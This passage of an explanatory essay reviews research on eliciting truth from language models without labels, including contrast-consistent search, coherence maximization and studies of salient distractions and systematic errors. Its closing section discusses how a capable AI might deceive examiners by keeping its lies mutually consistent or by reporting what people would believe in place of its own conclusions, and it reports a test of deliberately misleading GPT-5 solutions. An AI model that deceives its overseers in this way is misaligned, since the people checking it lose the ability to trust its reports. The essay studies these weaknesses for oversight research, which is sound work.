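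The theorems show that misleading probes exist, but not that the search will find one. A simple probe can only use information that is easy to read from the activations. It tends to find a *salient feature*, a property of the data that the model readily detects, whether or not that property relates to truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what real probes find.

In their first experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model read film reviews, and the probes were meant to classify each review as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the probes found by contrast-consistent search instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

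The next experiment used a more realistic distraction, a character called Alice. The text described her as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of each one, which the researchers chose at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Probes trained on correct answers still worked well, so the information about the review was still there. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes that predicted Alice's opinion may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the statement, rather than the opinion itself.

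A third experiment removed that shortcut. Alice now classified short texts by topic, and in the examples she gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no answer for the final text, but almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search still predicted the wrong answer she would have given. Other unsupervised methods mostly found the correct topic, so this failure was less general than the earlier ones.

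### Labels that predict each other

A later method avoids some of these problems by comparing answers to different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization. It labels a large set of claims as true or false and scores the whole set with

score = α × (sum of log P(label | claim, all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions)

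The first part, called mutual predictability, is high if the model could confidently guess each label from all the others, and the weight α sets how much it counts. It resembles coherence in the philosophical sense, since the labels have to support each other as well as avoid contradictions. The second part counts simple conflicts, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled true.

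There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program starts with about eight random labels and then picks further claims one at a time. It gives each claim the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the existing labels, resolves any contradictions, and usually keeps the result if the score has gone up. Early on, it sometimes accepts a lower score to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

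The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained in this way. The supplied labels were correct answers in every row except the third, where they were the judgments of individual crowd workers.

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Trained on supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
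| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

The method came within about a percentage point of training on correct answers and did better than training on crowd workers' judgments. On the blog posts, five people scored only 60%. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

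The researchers found these results suspiciously good, so they repeated some of them to check that no labels had leaked into the process. They can't rule out that the test questions were in the Llama models' original training data. The data for the Claude assistant were new, though, so this can't explain every result.

The checks for contradictions contributed less than the method's name suggests. Without them, accuracy on the misconceptions test fell only moderately. They were essential for comparing replies, because without them the program gave every claim the same label, which makes each label perfectly predictable from the rest. The checks mainly ruled out such empty solutions, and the program found the right labels mostly through mutual predictability.

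Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make their own method fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The sun poem was always the correct choice, but the model was asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. The question didn't mention the sun, and labels based on rhyme or imagery could be just as coherent. Coherence can help a model apply a standard it already has, but not work out which standard someone else has in mind.

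### When maximising coherence should work

In January 2026, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offered a theory of why such methods succeed. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

The negative of this is the number of bits needed to describe the answers to someone who has the model. Coherent answers have short descriptions because each one helps predict the next. Internal coherence maximization uses a close variant in which each answer depends on all the others, not only the earlier ones.

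Maximising coherence differs from choosing the most likely answer to each question. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The others use it on neither. On burgers, they split evenly between mustard and other sauces, and on chips, between ketchup and other sauces. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips are therefore each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35%. But the most likely combination is mayonnaise on both, at 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup.

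The example also shows that the most coherent set of answers isn't always the one with the most correct answers. Someone guessing a stranger's habits has the best chance of getting both sauces right by saying mayonnaise twice. But each of those guesses is right only 30% of the time, while mustard and ketchup would each be right 35% of the time.

The theory's main guarantee concerns a case where some correct answers are available. If a tester knows the answers to N randomly chosen questions, then with probability 1 − δ, a set's accuracy on those questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most

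√( (−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N )

Suppose the tester knows 1,000 answers and wants 95% certainty. The two accuracies can then differ by at most 11 percentage points for a set that takes 10 bits to describe, and by up to 32 for one that takes 100 bits. A short description therefore makes a small test more informative. The answers can still be wrong, because a simple false rule also has a short description. The tester needs known answers to detect such a rule, and the formula provides no guarantee without them.

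Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model's original training already supplies the equivalent of known answers. They conjecture that maximising coherence under a well-trained model amounts to also fitting the examples from its original training, if the number of new questions is suitable. They argue for this informally and don't claim a proof.

Qiu and colleagues did prove that the best guarantee of this kind comes from the model whose predictions are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. A model trained on a huge amount of text is usually the closest available, so coherence should work well on subjects where that text is a good guide to the truth. It should fail where the training text gives no indication of the right standard, as with the sun poems. The same reasoning suggests it will do badly where most of the text repeats a mistake, because a model can accurately predict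 what people write without predicting the truth. Qiu and colleagues add that the theorem concerns a lower limit on accuracy in bad cases, so another method could still do better in typical ones.

The experiments were small. A one-billion-parameter model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems, using its other answers as examples. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On problems outside that set, accuracy rose from about 30% to about 40%.

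The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, well above the final result, but nobody could have identified those rounds without knowing the answers. In early trials, some runs settled on narrow sets of answers that were highly coherent but often wrong, as Goodhart's law would predict. Drawing half of the new answers from the model's original state reduced this problem.

### Endorsements and political opinions

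In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier tests were too easy because nothing in the data stood out more than truth. They built harder tests and tried a range of methods on them, including contrast-consistent search. In place of internal coherence maximization, they used a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. It labels a set of examples, uses those labeled examples in the next round of labeling, and repeats.

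In their maths test, the models had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a problem. The researchers chose one solution at random and added a remark that a character agreed with it. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the endorsement lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient of the three.

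Their political test used public statements that fact-checkers had rated. Each statement had unrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. All the methods mostly tracked leaning when the researchers asked about it, and nearly all still tracked leaning more closely than accuracy when the researchers asked about accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many directions in the model's activations.

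These errors could easily pass a consistency check. For labeling purposes, a statement can't be both left-wing and right-wing, just as it can't be both true and false. A method that labels every left-wing statement true and every right-wing one false, or the reverse, produces labels that never contradict each other and are easy to predict from one another.

The methods were also too confident where no factual answer existed. The researchers mixed maths solutions with statements of political values and measured how much of the variation in each method's scores came from the maths. If a method gave confident scores only to the maths solutions, they would account for almost all of the variation. For every method without full supervision, they accounted for less than 60%, where 50% would mean equal confidence in both.

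Contrast-consistent search also did much worse when all the maths solutions used for training were correct. In that case every "Yes" statement is true and every "No" statement is false, so subtracting each group's average to remove the effect of the final word also removes most of the information about truth. Oddly, the method did at least as well as usual when all the solutions were incorrect.

Researchers have tried to stop these methods from detecting salient features instead of truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes only the most salient difference between statements, and the next most salient difference may not be truth. It proposes grouping similar statements and adjusting each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this in limited tests, and the results did not change their conclusions. Combining several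 methods, or adding easy questions with known answers, helped in some cases but not reliably.

Canavan and colleagues could see all these failures because they had the correct labels, which nobody has in the situations where unsupervised elicitation would be most valuable. A set of labels that tracks political leaning may look as orderly as one that tracks accuracy, and the user may learn of the mistake only when a decision based on those labels goes wrong.

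### Learning from consistent errors

A salient feature can mislead a method even if the model knows the truth, but a more basic problem is that the model may have learned something false. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training favours truth because true statements fit together and errors don't. Small language models learned from thousands of maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in the other all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed a single false rule.

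Krestnikov then divided the probability a model gave to the correct solution by the total it gave to that solution and every error of the relevant kind. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

| Size of model (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
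| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models favoured correct solutions over random errors, but no model favoured them over the false rule. The figures just below 50% in the last column don't show a preference for falsehood, since the wrong solutions were slightly shorter and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

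The low figures for small models with random errors are also partly due to the measure, because small models give some probability to solutions they have never seen. On a second set of problems, which were repeated more often, models with 12 million parameters or more preferred correct solutions.

A simpler comparison would have made the models look much better. If Krestnikov had compared each correct solution with only the one error in the training data, the largest model would have favoured the correct one 87% of the time. But a model with no preference for truth would also favour the correct solution in every such comparison, because when errors can take a dozen forms, it gives each one a probability of only about 4%. This scattering of errors is also why agreement between independent witnesses is good evidence.

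Two further experiments complicate the result. The first used a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution and left the rest of the working correct. Although the rule was perfectly consistent, all the models favoured the correct solution, with the largest scoring 55.6%. Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for this. In the second, making the rule more complex didn't increase the preference, which counts against the idea that models favour truth because it is simpler.

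In the other experiment, with models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, each problem had many possible errors, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which error appeared. The models could learn this pattern, and the correct share fell to 43–45%, compared with 54–57% when the choice of error was unpredictable. But the correct solution was still more probable than the particular error used in the training data. In one model, it received 65% of the combined probability of the two. The lower overall share may mean that the models were less sure of the correct answer, not that they had accepted the false pattern.

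Models also did not favor true statements over consistent errors in ordinary text. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs and on copies with systematic substitutions, such as Japan for France and Tokyo for Paris. The models rated the original as more likely than the altered copy in only 46% to 49% of cases.

When the false maths rule was more common than the correct one, the models mostly followed it. They preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when there were three wrong solutions for every two correct ones, and in 90% when there were four wrong solutions for every correct one. Consistency checks would therefore be most likely to miss widespread mistakes, because a model that had learned mostly the false rule would seldom contradict itself when asked repeatedly, while one that had learned both rules equally well often would.

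These models were tiny compared with the systems people use, and most of the evidence comes from artificial maths problems. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are trained further after learning from text.

### Wrong answers that repeat

In an economics exam, a distraction led language models to coherent wrong answers even though they had learned at least some of the relevant theory. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had one correct answer and came in two versions, one with a short irrelevant passage, or red herring. The models answered every version five times in separate conversations.

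The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reasoned before answering were more accurate overall, but the red herring lowered their accuracy by about as much.

The red herring barely changed most outward signs of quality. When the models had to explain their answers, the final answer followed from the written reasoning 86% of the time without the red herring and 85% with it. The average consistency of the five answers was also almost the same. But the share of explanations with correct reasoning fell from 58% to 46%, and the wrong answers generally followed from the flawed reasoning.

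The average stayed steady, but two groups of models changed in opposite directions. Models that reason by default became slightly less consistent when the red herring was present. Models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent, by about 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, while getting more answers wrong. This suggests that they settled on the same mistake each time. The evidence is indirect, because the score counts repeated correct answers as well as repeated wrong ones, and it comes from only five models.

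Repeating the question is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of error. Comparing the answers to the two versions would work better, since an irrelevant passage shouldn't change the answer. This check requires someone to know that the passage is irrelevant, as Akimitsu did from having written it.

Having a model review its own work has a similar weakness. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measured consistency by asking ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a certain property, such as a valid example of a medical concept. In a second prompt, each model judged whether its own output had that property. A model that gets the concept wrong can pass by producing a bad example and then approving it. This may help explain why the more consistent models in that study also reproduced more mistakes that doctors had identified.

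### Systems that mislead on purpose

None of these models had an obvious reason to hide the truth. Burns and colleagues argue that later systems may have one. If human evaluators penalise bad behaviour, a system could get higher rewards by lying about what it did. The researchers hoped its activations would still reveal the truth, but they did not test their method on a system that was deliberately lying.

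Consistency checks seem well suited to catching lies. True answers fit together automatically because they all describe the same world. A system that lies has to keep each lie consistent with its true statements and its other lies, and just twenty answers contain 190 pairs that could conflict.

Qiu and colleagues report some evidence that deception reduces coherence. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, and wrong solutions meant to be convincing. A very small model then judged both kinds. When it rated the solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher scores. When the researchers measured how much the solutions in a group helped predict each other, the honest ones scored higher, even though the problems were far too difficult for the small model to solve.

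But GPT-5 was told to make the wrong solutions convincing, not to make them agree with each other. A system that expected its examiners to compare its answers would have a reason to keep them consistent, and its skill at doing so will probably improve along with its other abilities. The examiners' advantage is therefore likely to be smallest with the most capable systems, whose answers are also the hardest for them to check directly.

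A misleading system could avoid inventing a story by reporting what people would believe instead of what it has worked out itself. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many kinds of people, because this helps the models predict what those people write. Such beliefs satisfy many of the same consistency conditions as knowledge, so adding more conditions may not distinguish the two. Collin Burns has suggested that a model would contain only a few such sets of beliefs, which researchers could list and examine. Farquhar and colleagues think there could be a great many, for different political groups, cultures and famous individuals.

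A system that imitated ordinary people exactly would probably fail some checks, because people's probabilities are often incoherent, as the intelligence analysts' were. One that reported what a careful, well-informed person would conclude could avoid this incoherence and still be wrong wherever that person would be wrong.

It is hard to tell from most of the evidence whether current methods find truth or only informed human opinion. Wen and colleagues achieved 90.9% on questions about common misconceptions, but the correct answers to those questions are also what well-informed people believe. Their blog-post task is more informative. The model identified the male author about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people, so the search for coherence recovered something that human judges mostly couldn't see. However, the model had no incentive to conceal this information, so the result doesn't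 show that the method would work on a model that did.

Asking more questions with known answers wouldn't reveal that a system reports what its examiners would believe rather than what is true. Its reports would be correct on every question the examiners can answer correctly, and would differ from the truth only where the examiners are mistaken or don't know the answer.
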